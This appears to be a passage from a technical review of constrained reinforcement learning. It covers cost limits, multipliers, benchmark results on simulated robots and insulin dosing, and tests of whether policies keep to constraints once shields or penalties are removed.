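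The proofs cover deterministic problems with finitely many states and actions, and the evidence for robustness comes only from experiments. An entropy-regularized policy gives every available action some probability, so if the designer penalizes fatal actions instead of removing them, the agent will occasionally take a fatal action. With a penalty, complete safety requires that the penalty be large enough and that the deployed agent always pick its most probable action. The penalty must also grow with the temperature, because a large enough entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

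### Learning under a hard limit

An agent may fail to learn a policy that earns reward without any violations, even when one exists. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a benchmark of six tasks built in the engine of the video game Doom. The tasks are designed so that an agent can always avoid costs, and each has a soft and a hard version.

In the soft versions, the agent has a cost budget. One task is to collect items on platforms surrounded by lava, and each step on the lava takes one of the agent's 1,000 health points. In the hard version, touching the lava takes all 1,000 and ends the episode. Another task is to deliver weapons without exceeding a carrying capacity. An overloaded agent slows down in the soft version, but in the hard version it loses all the weapons it is carrying.

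The table shows the average return at the easiest level for agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | Soft version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons | 7.51 | 0.01 |
| Collect items around lava | 42.40 | 1.15 |
| Collect health items and avoid harmful ones | 36.37 | 0.01 |
| Shoot enemies and spare bystanders | 29.09 | 0.15 |
| Climb down a cave | 147.24 | 194.40 |
| Detonate barrels away from bystanders | 21.49 | 0.03 |

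In five of the six tasks, the agents learned to do almost nothing. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since an agent that is penalized heavily for every mistake stops trying things before it finds a safe way to earn reward. Part of the drop in reward occurs simply because episodes that end early leave less time to earn it. An ordinary agent that ignored the safety constraint also fell from 50.78 to 18.09 in the health-item task. Still, it earned more than the constrained agent in every hard task except the cave. There it jumped, took fall damage and ended the episode with a return of 38.40, while the constrained agent learned to climb down safely in most episodes.

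In the hard version of the weapons task, the cap becomes slack or nearly slack. An overloaded agent loses its weapons and the reward for delivering them, so overloading no longer increases its return. The ordinary agent learned to leave the heavier weapons behind, although it received no cost signal. The benchmark assigns a cost of 10 to each breach of capacity, and this agent's average cost was 0.70, or about one breach in 14 episodes. Its return was 13.97, compared with 9.68 in the soft version.

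Wagner and colleagues trace some of the excessive caution to the algorithms. For instance, when Achiam and colleagues' algorithm cannot bring cost within the limit in a single small update, it updates the policy only to reduce cost as fast as possible, without regard to reward. Suppose the only reward lies beyond a room with one safe action and one dangerous action. The best policy enters the room and takes the safe action. Early in training, though, the agent sometimes takes the dangerous one, and the quickest way to reduce cost is to enter the room less often. In a small example of this kind, Wagner and colleagues show that the algorithm can never make the agent more likely to enter the room than it was at the start.

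Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the available cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. They prove that in finite problems an idealized version converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best return among policies with that cost.

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on simulated robots with a cost limit of zero, counting the return of any episode with a violation as zero. On a circle-driving task, SB-TRPO avoided all violations in 99% of episodes and had an average return of 7.5. The older algorithm was equally safe, but its average return was only 0.96. On a harder navigation task, SB-TRPO was safe in 68% of episodes and averaged 1.6, while the older algorithm was safe in 86% and averaged −1.3. None of the tested algorithms came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and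 colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

### When zero tolerance is expensive

A strict ban can give up far more reward than the harm it prevents would justify, especially when outcomes are random. Suppose the path around the flower bed runs right beside it, and on each trip the robot has one chance in 1,000 of skidding in. The only route without this risk goes around the whole building and earns 5 points less per trip. Over 40 trips, a strict ban loses 200 points and prevents an expected 0.04 entries, or 5,000 points per entry prevented. Giving up that much may be reasonable to keep a robot from falling down a stairwell onto somebody, but not to protect flowers.

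Randomness can thus make a ban binding even if the region contains nothing of value. If the only riskless option is to stay at the charging dock, a strict ban ends deliveries. If even the dock carries some risk, no policy complies. Massiani and colleagues (2021) suggest limiting the probability of failure for systems that no policy can keep safe with certainty. Tomilin and colleagues place self-driving cars in this category because pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are imperfect. They contrast these cars with the control of a nuclear reactor, which leaves no margin for error.

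Loosening a limit does not always increase reward much. When Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit from 0 to 15 for the existing algorithms, the agents in the easier tasks used the extra allowance and became much less safe, while their returns improved little. In the harder tasks, returns rose modestly and safety clearly declined. Because the boundary theorem holds however small the gain per violation, a positive limit can reduce safety a lot while adding very little reward. A better algorithm might have gained more from the same allowance.

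## Experiments with limits on cost, speed and resources

Under a binding limit, the best policy incurs as much cost as the limit allows. Trained agents only approximate the best policy, so experiments are needed to show how closely they follow this rule. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, which researchers can train many times under different limits.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a benchmark of 18 simulated tasks. Each task has a reward function for performance and separate cost functions for safety, and each episode starts with a new random layout so that an agent cannot memorize a route. The paper also proposed reporting the average cost over all of training, because an agent that trains in the real world can do harm while it learns.

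Ray and colleagues included agents trained without any constraint to show that good performance on these tasks did not automatically bring safe behaviour. Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, are not a random sample of safety rules, because their designers looked for tasks in which safety and reward conflict. Their results show a good deal about how agents behave under binding limits, but nothing about how common such limits are.

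### Eight tasks under two limits each

Spoor and colleagues used four navigation tasks and four speed tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a small robot moves around a plane and incurs costs for touching certain objects or areas. In the speed tasks, a legged robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it exceeds a speed threshold.

They traced each frontier with 25 fixed penalties and also trained agents under two cost limits per task. At each limit, they compared the best fixed penalty from the frontier, a multiplier with the ordinary update rule, and a multiplier that also responds to the size of the current violation. With ten random seeds per setting, this came to 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

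The frontiers had three shapes. The frontier rose steadily on the button-pressing task and levelled off early on the circle-running task. When a one-legged hopping robot had to obey a speed threshold, its return rose steeply up to a cost of about 25, slowly from there to about 300, and then steeply again.

The true frontier is concave, so it cannot have that shape. Either the learning algorithm missed better policies in the middle, or averaging over noisy runs distorted the curve.

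In every task, the tighter limit required a larger fixed penalty. When the task was driving to a series of goals, the best penalty was 4.67 for a limit of 10 and 2.31 for a limit of 25. For the hopping robot, it was 1.11 for a limit of 25 and 0.07 for a limit of 400. This is consistent with a shadow price that falls as the limit loosens. But the training code rescales the cost gradient so that a penalty of 1 gives reward and cost equal weight, so the penalties are not themselves shadow prices.

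The table shows the average results for the multiplier with the ordinary update rule.

| Task | Limits | Mean cost | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run in a circle | 10 / 25 | 9.6 / 19.9 | 42.4 / 41.8 |
| Drive to goals | 10 / 25 | 9.1 / 25.5 | 6.6 / 22.8 |
| Press buttons | 10 / 25 | 7.8 / 26.7 | 0.5 / 5.6 |
| Push a box | 10 / 25 | 8.9 / 25.4 | 0.6 / 4.4 |
| One-legged hopper, speed | 25 / 400 | 24.5 / 357.8 | 1,683 / 1,683 |
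| Two-legged walker, speed | 25 / 400 | 22.6 / 381.7 | 3,128 / 3,400 |
| Two-legged runner, speed | 25 / 400 | 22.3 / 315.4 | 2,746 / 2,940 |
| Four-legged robot, speed | 25 / 400 | 27.8 / 323.5 | 3,387 / 2,727 |

In all 16 cases, the final cost was between 78% and 111% of the limit, but raising the limit did not always increase the return. When the limit on speeding rose from 25 to 400 steps, the hopper went from about 25 speeding steps per episode to about 358 and earned the same return. The four-legged robot earned less at the higher limit, although its results varied widely between runs.

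The robot could use the extra speed to earn more return. With a fixed penalty, the two-legged runner earned an average return of 4,089 at a cost of 284, whereas with the multiplier it earned 2,940 at a cost of 315. The update rule probably explains the difference. A multiplier shrinks whenever cost is below the limit, so the penalty on speeding weakens and cost can rise even if the robot has not yet learned to turn speed into return.

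Spoor and colleagues conclude that the speed tasks are more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their frontiers are steeper, although they say that different scales of return and cost can explain the steepness. The comparison does not work because the slope is measured in return per unit of cost, so it changes with the units. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make every frontier ten times steeper without making any limit more restrictive.

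The task that loses more return under a tighter limit can differ depending on whether the loss is measured per unit of cost or as a share of return. Under the fixed penalties, the walker lost about 4.1 units of return per unit of cost when the limit tightened from 400 to 25, and the goal-driving robot lost about 1.1 when its limit tightened from 25 to 10. But the walker lost 38% of its return, and the goal-driving robot lost 76%. Losses per unit of cost can be compared within one task, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every algorithm with at least one limit from a steep part of the frontier and one from a flat part.

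### Regions that bind and caps that do not

The goal-driving task has hazard areas on the floor, and the shortest way to the next goal often crosses one. Raising the cost limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled the return, from 6.62 to 22.83, and raised the cost from 9.06 to 25.52. The robot gained about one unit of return for each extra unit of cost. The second kind of multiplier failed to enforce the limit of 10. Agents trained with it had a mean cost of 27.47 and a return of 22.34, more than three times the return of the compliant agents.

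On the circle task, by contrast, the looser limit doubled the cost without changing the return beyond the variation between runs. Both tasks penalize the robot for where it goes, but at these limits, access to the penalized area adds almost nothing to the return in the circle task and a great deal in the other.

Caps on quantities also divide into those on the reward frontier and those that mark forbidden regions. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained one unconstrained algorithm and seven safe ones on every task for 500 million steps with ten seeds, using a cost limit of 25. The table gives the unconstrained agent's mean cost on four of the tasks at the easiest level.

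| | Cost above the limit of 25 | Cost within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Robot arm that should not pass over marked zones: 84.8 | Two-legged walker that should not step on marked patches: 15.0 |
| Cap on a quantity | Humanoid with a speed cap: 1,153 | Humanoid with a height cap, as under a low ceiling: 20.2 |

On the tasks in the left column, the best agent within the limit earned less reward than the unconstrained agent, by 14% with the robot arm and 55% with the speed cap.

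On the two tasks in the right column, cost stayed below the limit of 25. None of the seven safe algorithms had a mean cost above 17.7 on either task, and Tomilin and colleagues report that the methods they tracked never exceeded the limit even during training. On the walker task, the best safe agent earned slightly more than the unconstrained one. The safe agents still stepped on some patches and rose above the ceiling at times, so a limit of zero might have lowered their reward even though a limit of 25 did not.

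On the height task, the constrained agent earned 2,793, compared with 5,230 for the unconstrained one. This is odd because a multiplier that starts at zero should stay there as long as cost is within the limit, so the two agents should have learned much the same behaviour. The benchmark's multiplier works with a limit per step, here 25/1,000 = 0.025, which may explain part of the gap. An episode that ends after 200 steps with a total cost of 10 is well within the limit of 25, but its cost per step is 0.05, twice the permitted rate. An agent that often falls over early could therefore incur a penalty even if its total cost never exceeds 25 in any episode.

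Small changes to a task pushed the unconstrained agent over the limit. The walker's cost rose to 36.7 when the maximum gap between patches shrank from 6 metres to 2, and the humanoid's cost rose to 52.1 when the ceiling was lowered from 1.30 metres to 1.15. An unconstrained agent trained with a second algorithm also exceeded 25 on the height task, even at the easiest level. An agent's low cost is therefore only weak evidence that a limit is slack.

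A high cost does not prove that a limit binds. On the benchmark's own goal-driving task at the middle level, the unconstrained agent had a reward of 30.0 and a cost of 97.3, while one of the safe algorithms had a reward of 73.3 and a cost of 24.6. The unconstrained agent was driving through hazards and performing badly. Comparing agents with and without a constraint is therefore reliable only if both are trained well.

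The best evidence that a limit can determine cost comes from varying the training settings. On the box-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with an ordinary multiplier under 11 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, with three seeds each. Mean return ranged from 4.7 to 81.2, but mean cost ranged only from 24.6 to 25.1, so skilled and unskilled agents alike used the whole allowance. Cost does not always match the limit this closely, since the ten-seed run with the standard settings had a mean cost of 17.6.

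Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents with a multiplier under limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the score much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it. A concave frontier would produce this pattern.

Algorithms differ in how much of the allowed cost they use. Tomilin and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, both with a multiplier, on the goal-driving task and a speed task. One used most of the 25 units allowed, while the other settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4 on the two tasks and earned less reward. On the hardest version of the walker task, agents trained under the limit from the start were too cautious. Agents trained first without a constraint and then under the limit used more of the allowed cost and earned more reward.

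Fan and colleagues used the distance between cost and limit as a measure of performance, reasoning that unused allowance can mean lost reward. On the goal-driving task, their boundary-seeking algorithm came closer to the limit than two older algorithms, but neither of them uses a multiplier. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments on the same task, the ordinary multiplier already brought the cost to 25.52 with a limit of 25. The result supports steering towards the limit, but a special algorithm may not be needed to reach it.

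### Speed caps

The designer of a speed task chooses a threshold speed and the number of steps on which the robot may exceed it. Tomilin and colleagues set the threshold as a percentage of the speed that an unconstrained agent reached with the same body: 100% at the easiest level, 75% at the middle level and 50% at the hardest. For the humanoid, these thresholds are 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 metres per second.

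A cap at half the unconstrained speed necessarily binds if reward increases with speed. The cap at 100% of that speed also turned out to bind. The unconstrained humanoid exceeded it on 1,153 steps in episodes of up to 2,000, so the reference speed was evidently not the fastest it could go. A cap set at the current agent's speed can start to reduce reward once training produces a faster agent.

With a multiplier, the humanoid's return fell as the cap got lower, from 2,443 at the easiest level to 1,594 at the middle level and 844 at the hardest. Part of the difference may be chance, because the unconstrained agent's return also varied across the three levels (5,376, 5,966 and 2,583), even though it ignored the cap.

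The constrained humanoid used only 12 to 15 of its 25 permitted speeding steps. This need not contradict the boundary theorem, because an agent that has not quite reached the best policy can leave half of this allowance unused and lose very little reward. The allowance lets the robot exceed the speed threshold for at most 25 of 2,000 steps, or about 1% of the time, which is too little for a heavy body to gain much. The threshold itself lowers reward considerably because it restricts the robot's speed for almost the entire episode.

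*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the benchmark's speed threshold but set the cost limit to half the cost that an unconstrained agent incurred. The limits for four robots were 250, 333, 465 and 450, so the unconstrained agents must have been speeding on roughly 500 to 930 steps per episode. Under such generous limits, speeding is worth much more than in the humanoid's task, and the agents used the allowance. The table shows the mean cost as a percentage of the limit for the five algorithms tested.

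| Algorithm | Hopper | Walker | Four-legged robot | Two-legged runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 94% | 88% | 120% | 82% |
| EPO | 87% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| FOCOPS | 102% | 116% | 95% | 115% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 104% | 89% | 100% | 115% |
| PCPO, the new method | 96% | 94% | 96% | 96% |

These algorithms enforce the limit in quite different ways, but all 20 averages are between 82% and 120% of it. Seven averages exceed the limit, including one that rounds to 100%.

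The pattern also holds across simulators. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a speed threshold of 2.62 metres per second in both their own benchmark and Safety-Gymnasium. The two benchmarks compute ground contact differently and use different versions of the learning algorithm. In both, the return levelled off near 3,000 while the cost oscillated around the limit of 25.

### Why agents near a limit exceed it

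When an agent's cost is close to the limit, a small error can push it over. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with the two kinds of self-adjusting multiplier ended with a mean cost above the limit in 11 of 32 cases. Agents trained with the ordinary update rule exceeded it four times, by at most 2.75 units. Those trained with the other rule exceeded it seven times, twice by more than 17 units, although the experiments tried only one setting for that rule.

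The average cost can be within the limit even when many runs exceed it. On the button-pressing task with a limit of 25, agents with the second kind of multiplier had a mean cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39 across seeds. If the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of training runs produce an agent that breaks the limit. To reduce that to 5%, the designer would need a mean of 25 − 1.645 × 8.39, or about 11. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they care about. On this task, that would greatly reduce return. With the ordinary multiplier, return fell from 5.59 to 0.47 when the limit went from 25 to 10.

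The spread is hard to measure with only a few training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with 20 seeds on every task at the easiest level and checked how certain the results would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the mean to either side with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so their interval was narrower than the one from all 20. Finding that three trained agents stay within the limit is therefore weak evidence that another agent trained the same way would.

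The algorithm also has to estimate how far the current policy is from the limit. Spoor and colleagues collected 20,000 steps between updates, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 40, the mean over 20 episodes has a standard error of 40/√20, or about 9. A policy with a true average cost of 30 will therefore often appear to comply with a limit of 25. Fan and colleagues combine such averages with a neural network's predictions of future cost. They call the combination a heuristic with no general guarantee that it is unbiased, and their convergence proofs assume that the algorithm has the exact distance from the limit.

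Violations can be much larger during training than at the end of it. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four safe algorithms on the humanoid's speed task. All four ended within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. For one of the three, the excess averaged over all of training was larger than the limit itself, which was 25. Ray and colleagues wanted benchmarks to report this kind of harm.

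Yang and colleagues attribute such overshoots to penalties that begin only after a violation. Their method adds a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. If u is the unused allowance, the barrier acts like a multiplier of

1/(τu),

where τ is a constant that the designer chooses. With τ = 10, this multiplier is 0.01 when 10 units are left, 0.1 when one unit is left and 1 when a tenth of a unit is left. It stops growing once it reaches τ, which here happens at u = 0.01.

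The two-speed robot has a shadow price of 4, so its best policy under the barrier is the one where 1/(10u) equals 4, which gives u = 0.025. The barrier starts penalizing the robot earlier, but the robot still uses nearly all of its 25 fast steps. If a fast step gained more than τ, the barrier could not restrain the robot at all, because beyond the limit it is an ordinary fixed penalty that is too small.

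The new method kept the mean cost 4% to 6% below the limit and had the highest mean return on all four robots. Its results also varied less between runs. For the two-legged runner, the 95% confidence interval for the cost was ±16 units, compared with ±294 for the algorithm with a multiplier. Steadier training therefore let the method stay closer to the limit without violating it, which helps an agent under a binding limit more than a stricter target would.

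Noise does much less damage when the limit is slack. The walker that had to avoid patches on its path settled at a cost of around 16 because a higher cost earned it no more reward, and random variation of a few units did not bring it to the limit of 25. When a limit is binding, optimization removes this margin.

### Budgets for actions

A resource budget limits how often an agent may act, or how much of a resource it may use. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that decide at each step whether to intervene and, if so, whether with an immediate or a lasting effect. In one task, the agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Fast-acting insulin corrects a spike in blood sugar, and slow-acting insulin lowers the level for hours. Each episode covers one day in five-minute steps,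 and the aim is to keep blood sugar between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

The agent has a budget of 40 interventions per day. It can observe how many are left, and the software blocks further doses once they run out. In the run that Mguni and colleagues used for comparison, the agent made exactly 40 interventions and kept blood sugar in range 91.04% of the time.

They then trained another agent with a penalty of 0.1 in place of the hard budget. It kept blood sugar in range 96.67% of the time and made 82.6 interventions per day, 106.5% more than the budget of 40. It made about 126 per day early in training and never came close to 40. The agent could control blood sugar better by intervening more often, and the penalty was too small to prevent this.

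The second agent used 42.6 more interventions and gained 5.63 percentage points of time in range, or about 0.13 points per additional intervention. The first 40 had averaged at most 2.28 points each. The budget was therefore at a level where doubling the interventions improved time in range only modestly.

The experiment has several weaknesses. It consists of one training run per version on one simulated patient. The agent with the penalty also could not observe a remaining budget, so the versions differed in two ways. Its return, which includes charges for intervening, was slightly lower than that of the agent with the hard budget (−28.99 compared with −28.27). Removing a limit cannot lower the best possible return, so if the two figures are comparable, the agent with the penalty had not found its best policy. Mguni and colleagues tested only one size of penalty, and a larger one would presumably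 have reduced the number of doses. The result does show that a penalty does not guarantee that an agent will stay within a limit. The hard budget held because the software blocked the 41st intervention, whatever the agent had learned.

Agents can also use less than their budget because they have learned too little. Two algorithms that treated the insulin budget as a cost limit made only 27 and 31 interventions on average and kept blood sugar in range about 12% and 11% of the time. In almost every episode, blood sugar left the target range after the first 32 steps and never returned. Mguni and colleagues attribute the poor results more to the kind of learning algorithm, which made far fewer updates in the same number of steps, than to the way it handled the budget. An algorithm of the same kind without a cost limit did about as badly.

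On a task of managing a warehouse, the budget was slack or nearly so. The agent could place up to 60 orders in 100 periods. Mguni and colleagues' agent placed 38.9 on average and met 100% of demand. Each order had a price, and no demand was left for further orders to serve, so the agent left about a third of the budget unspent. Another agent with the same information and the same budget placed 51.6 orders, also met all demand and earned a lower return. (Mguni and colleagues count interventions slightly differently from the software that enforces the budget, so the unspent share is approximate.)

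The tightest budgets applied to a running robot that normally acts at all 1,000 steps of an episode. Under hard budgets of 50, 100 and 200 interventions, the agents used every intervention allowed. Mguni and colleagues' agent had returns of 14.8, 34.3 and 196.5, compared with an average of 1,650 without a budget. Each extra intervention added about 0.4 to the return between the first two budgets and 1.6 between the second and third. On the frontier produced by a limit on average cost, this gain can only fall or stay the same. It can rise here because the budget holds in every episode, so the agent cannot save interventions from one episode for another. A robot that may act at only a few steps hardly gets moving, and a few more steps help it most once it can run. The results varied a lot across the five seeds, so the exact values matter less than the rise in gain per intervention.

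The budget also changed which interventions the agent chose. With 200 interventions available, it used 19.6% of them on actions with a lasting effect. With 100 or 50 available, the share was about 41%. A cap on the number of actions encourages the agent to choose actions that achieve more, so halving the cap can reduce its influence by much less than half.

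## What it means for a constraint to be internalized, and how it is tested

The insulin agent with a hard budget stopped at 40 doses because the software blocked the 41st, so the experiment did not show whether the agent would have stopped without the block. Blocks, penalties and shields are forms of enforcement, which makes an agent comply from outside its learned policy. A constraint is internalized if the learned policy still satisfies it after the enforcement is removed. This definition concerns only what the policy does, not why. The definition also needs a stated test, because a policy may follow a rule for an afternoon but no longer follow it after another week of training.

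### Three tests

The tests below become more demanding from first to last.

1. The switch-off test: freeze the policy so that it no longer learns, switch enforcement off and count violations.
2. The continued-training test: switch enforcement off and go on training the policy on reward alone.
3. The changed-conditions test: switch enforcement off, change the situation or the reward, and see whether the policy still complies, with or without further training.

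A frozen policy can pass the switch-off test even if the constraint is binding. Suppose the two-speed robot has learned from a penalty to take 25 fast steps per shift. The penalty acts only through training updates, so when the updates stop, the robot keeps taking 25 fast steps, even though each additional one would add 4 to its reward. Every evaluation of a finished policy trained with an ordinary penalty or multiplier is therefore already a switch-off test. The test is more informative for a shield, because a shield acts whenever the agent does.

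The continued-training test separates binding constraints from slack ones much more clearly. By definition, no reward-maximizing policy satisfies a binding constraint. So if training on reward alone reaches a reward-maximizing policy, that policy will violate the constraint, no matter where training started.

That may take a long time. Let p be the probability of a fast step, and let one parameter θ control it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The robot's expected return is 6,000 + 4,000p, so the gradient with respect to θ is

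4,000p(1 − p).

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training pushes the robot towards more fast steps. But the push is weak when fast steps are rare, with a gradient of 97.5 at p = 0.025 and only 4 at p = 0.001. With plain gradient ascent in small steps, a robot that starts with one fast step in 1,000 takes about 22 times as long to reach p = 0.5 as one that starts with 25 in 1,000. A robot that never takes a fast step never learns that fast steps bring more reward. A binding constraint can therefore survive a short continued-training test, especially after strict enforcement, so a test result means little unless it is reported with the length of the extra training and the amount of exploration.

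Slack constraints also differ in whether reward supports them. Entering the stairwell ends the robot's shift, so training on deliveries makes entry even less likely. The wet and dry routes are equally quick, so reward does not push the policy towards either, and random variation in training can move it onto the wet floor despite the ban. An entropy bonus would push it towards using both routes equally often.

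The changed-conditions test can show that a system complied for reasons unrelated to the rule. A robot whose motor cannot exceed 0.8 metres per second will stay within a limit of 1 metre per second however much further training it receives. If its policy is to run the motor at full power, a new motor that reaches 1.2 metres per second will make it break the limit in the first corridor, without any further learning.

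All three tests need a comparison with an agent trained without the constraint. The two-legged walker in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark kept its cost within the limit of 25 without any safety training. If a walker trained with the constraint also stayed within the limit after the constraint was removed, that would not show that it had learned anything from the constraint.

### Learning under a shield

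A shield can keep an agent perfectly safe during training without teaching it anything about safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common type of shield that replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one. Under a speed cap of 1 metre per second, a robot that proposes 1.2, 1.5 or 3 will drive at 1. All three proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward, so the agent's experience gives it no reason to prefer 1.2 to 3. This effect is called action aliasing.

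The effect of action aliasing on training depends on where the engineer puts the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent learns from the results of its proposals but gets no information about the replacement. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the return of each action, and improve the policy by following the critic's slope. An accurate critic gives the proposals 1.2 and 3 the same value, so the slope between them is zero.

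If the filter is part of the policy, training depends on how the executed action changes with the proposed action. Above the cap, the executed action doesn't change, so the slope is again zero. With several action dimensions, the slope is zero only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, so the policy can still learn to move along the boundary but not to come back inside.

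Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same for both placements of the filter. For algorithms that learn the value of states but not of individual actions, even the training updates are identical. The placements differ for algorithms with deterministic policies. A real critic always has some error, which can leave some slope for the policy to follow, but the filter's own slope is exactly zero however accurate the critic is. In their experiments, the plain version with the filter in the policy often failed to converge on the more complex tasks.

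When a cap is binding, a shield can train the agent to propose unsafe actions. Suppose a robot's speed is capped at 1 metre per second, reward rises with speed, and exploration adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second to the speed the robot aims for. If it aims for 1, half of its attempts fall below the cap, and its average executed speed is 0.96. If it aims for 1.3, nearly every attempt exceeds the cap, the shield reduces it to 1, and the average is almost exactly 1. Aiming above the cap therefore earns more reward, but a robot trained to aim for 1.3 will drive at that speed if someone switches the shield off.

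The usual remedy is to penalize the agent when the filter changes its action. Markgraf and colleagues subtract from the reward w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 2, a proposal of 1.3 that is 0.3 away from the executed action lowers the reward by 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 at each step. The table shows the average number of interventions per episode for a deterministic policy with the filter in the environment.

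| Task | No penalty | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Stabilize a quadrotor | 194 | 64 | 46 |
| Run a building's battery and heat pump | 17 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Steer around obstacles to a goal | 84 | 80 | 97 |

In the quadrotor and obstacle tasks, the effect of the penalty depended on whether safety conflicted with reward. The quadrotor's safe states surround its target point, so safe actions usually also earn high reward. The penalty reduced interventions by three quarters, and the average return improved from −49 to −43. In the obstacle task, at least one obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, and the action that would be best without the obstacles is usually unsafe. The penalty hardly reduced interventions at any weight, and with w = 2 the return fell from −34 to −48.

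Markgraf and colleagues got better results on the obstacle task with a different training signal. With the filter in the policy, they added the distance between proposed and executed actions directly to the training loss. Interventions per episode fell from 82 to between 40 and 44, depending on the weight of the added term, and returns improved from −51 to between −26 and −29. The agent still needed at least 40 interventions per episode, so it had not internalized the constraint.

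Markgraf and colleagues left the filter on when they evaluated the policies, so they ran none of the three tests. However, a filter that never changes an action has no effect on the episode, so a policy that needs no interventions would have behaved identically without it. The building controller with w = 2 needed none, so it would have passed the switch-off test on the episodes they evaluated, but its return was lower, at −21 instead of −16.

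*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that safe execution in training does not ensure useful learning. Its safeguard shortens any planned movement of a robot arm that would leave the permitted range. In one version, training took account of how the amount of shortening depended on the policy's proposal. The other version was identical except that this information was blocked. Both versions kept every step within the limits because the safeguard stayed on. On a task of placing a shoe, the success rate was 98% with the information and 3% without it. On a task of placing a cup, where only position limits applied, the rates were 97% and 95%. These experiments measured competence under a safeguard and did not test retention.

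### Policies that ran without their safeguards

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, ran the switch-off test on a simulated racing car. They point out that a shield guarantees that the filtered actions are safe, but not that the underlying policy is. They therefore used a filter to correct the network during training and then let the network drive without the filter.

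The network learned by imitating an expert controller, which left the track limits or turned the wrong way in 26% of episodes. Up to eight safety steps followed each imitation step. Each safety step moved the network's current actions towards the nearest actions that the filter would accept. The table shows the results without a filter, from 120 starting positions for each trained network.

| Training | Episodes with a violation | Mean lap time |
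|---|---|---|
| Imitate the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitate the expert with its actions filtered | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitate the expert, with a safety penalty at its best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternate imitation with safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Complying with the limits did not noticeably slow the safest network, which was about as fast as the one trained by plain imitation. The result depends on the size of the safety steps. At the three smallest of five settings, violations occurred in about 13% of episodes, little better than plain imitation.

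The safety steps probably worked mainly by changing the training data. The network did part of the driving during training, and the expert supplied the correct action for each state the car reached. A safer network reaches different states, so its training data differs. Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on the data from one run with safety steps. These networks violated the limits in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for networks trained on data from a run without safety steps. A network could therefore learn much of the retained safety from the examples, without receiving a safety correction.

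In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent would keep out of a danger zone that nothing prevented it from entering. The agent was a point moving around a square, with a circular danger zone in the middle that had an especially hazardous core. Its starting points and goals lay outside the zone, but direct routes between them often crossed it.

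Their algorithm estimates the probability that each action will lead to the goal. To teach the constraint, they set the training target for every unsafe action to zero, as if it always ended in failure. They also tried two interventions during training, alone and in combination with the zero targets. In one, the software replaced an unsafe action with the best safe alternative. In the other, it blocked the action and left the agent where it was.

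For the test, Zhang and colleagues disabled all interventions and recorded 5,000 trajectories per method and setting, across five random seeds. Almost all versions of their algorithm reached the goals accurately and avoided the core. Two simpler imitation algorithms did better after training with replacement than after training with blocking, presumably because a replacement gives an imitator an example of what to do instead, while a block gives it only an example of standing still. Agents that learned from rewards and penalties often either reached the goal through the hazard or avoided the hazard only because they never got near the goal.

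This is good evidence that a policy can retain a forbidden region, but this region was easy to retain. The agent could move only up, down, left or right, in steps of 0.05. It needs about 40 steps to get from (−0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5) whether it zigzags through the zone or goes around the corner of the square, so avoiding the zone doesn't make that trip longer. A trip straight across the middle, however, does require a detour. The comparison also did not include a version of the algorithm trained with no safety measure, which would have shown how often the agent enters the core by default.

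The same researchers taught agents a rule that depends on the past. An agent travelling between opposite corners of a square had to pass through one of the other two corners, and its direction of travel determined which one. During training, the researchers discarded any stretch of experience that would have served as an example of skipping the required corner, and they treated whole trips that broke the rule as failures. These agents followed the rule more reliably than agents that received a penalty at the end of each bad trip. Since the rule affected only the training signal, this experiment also amounts to a switch-off test.

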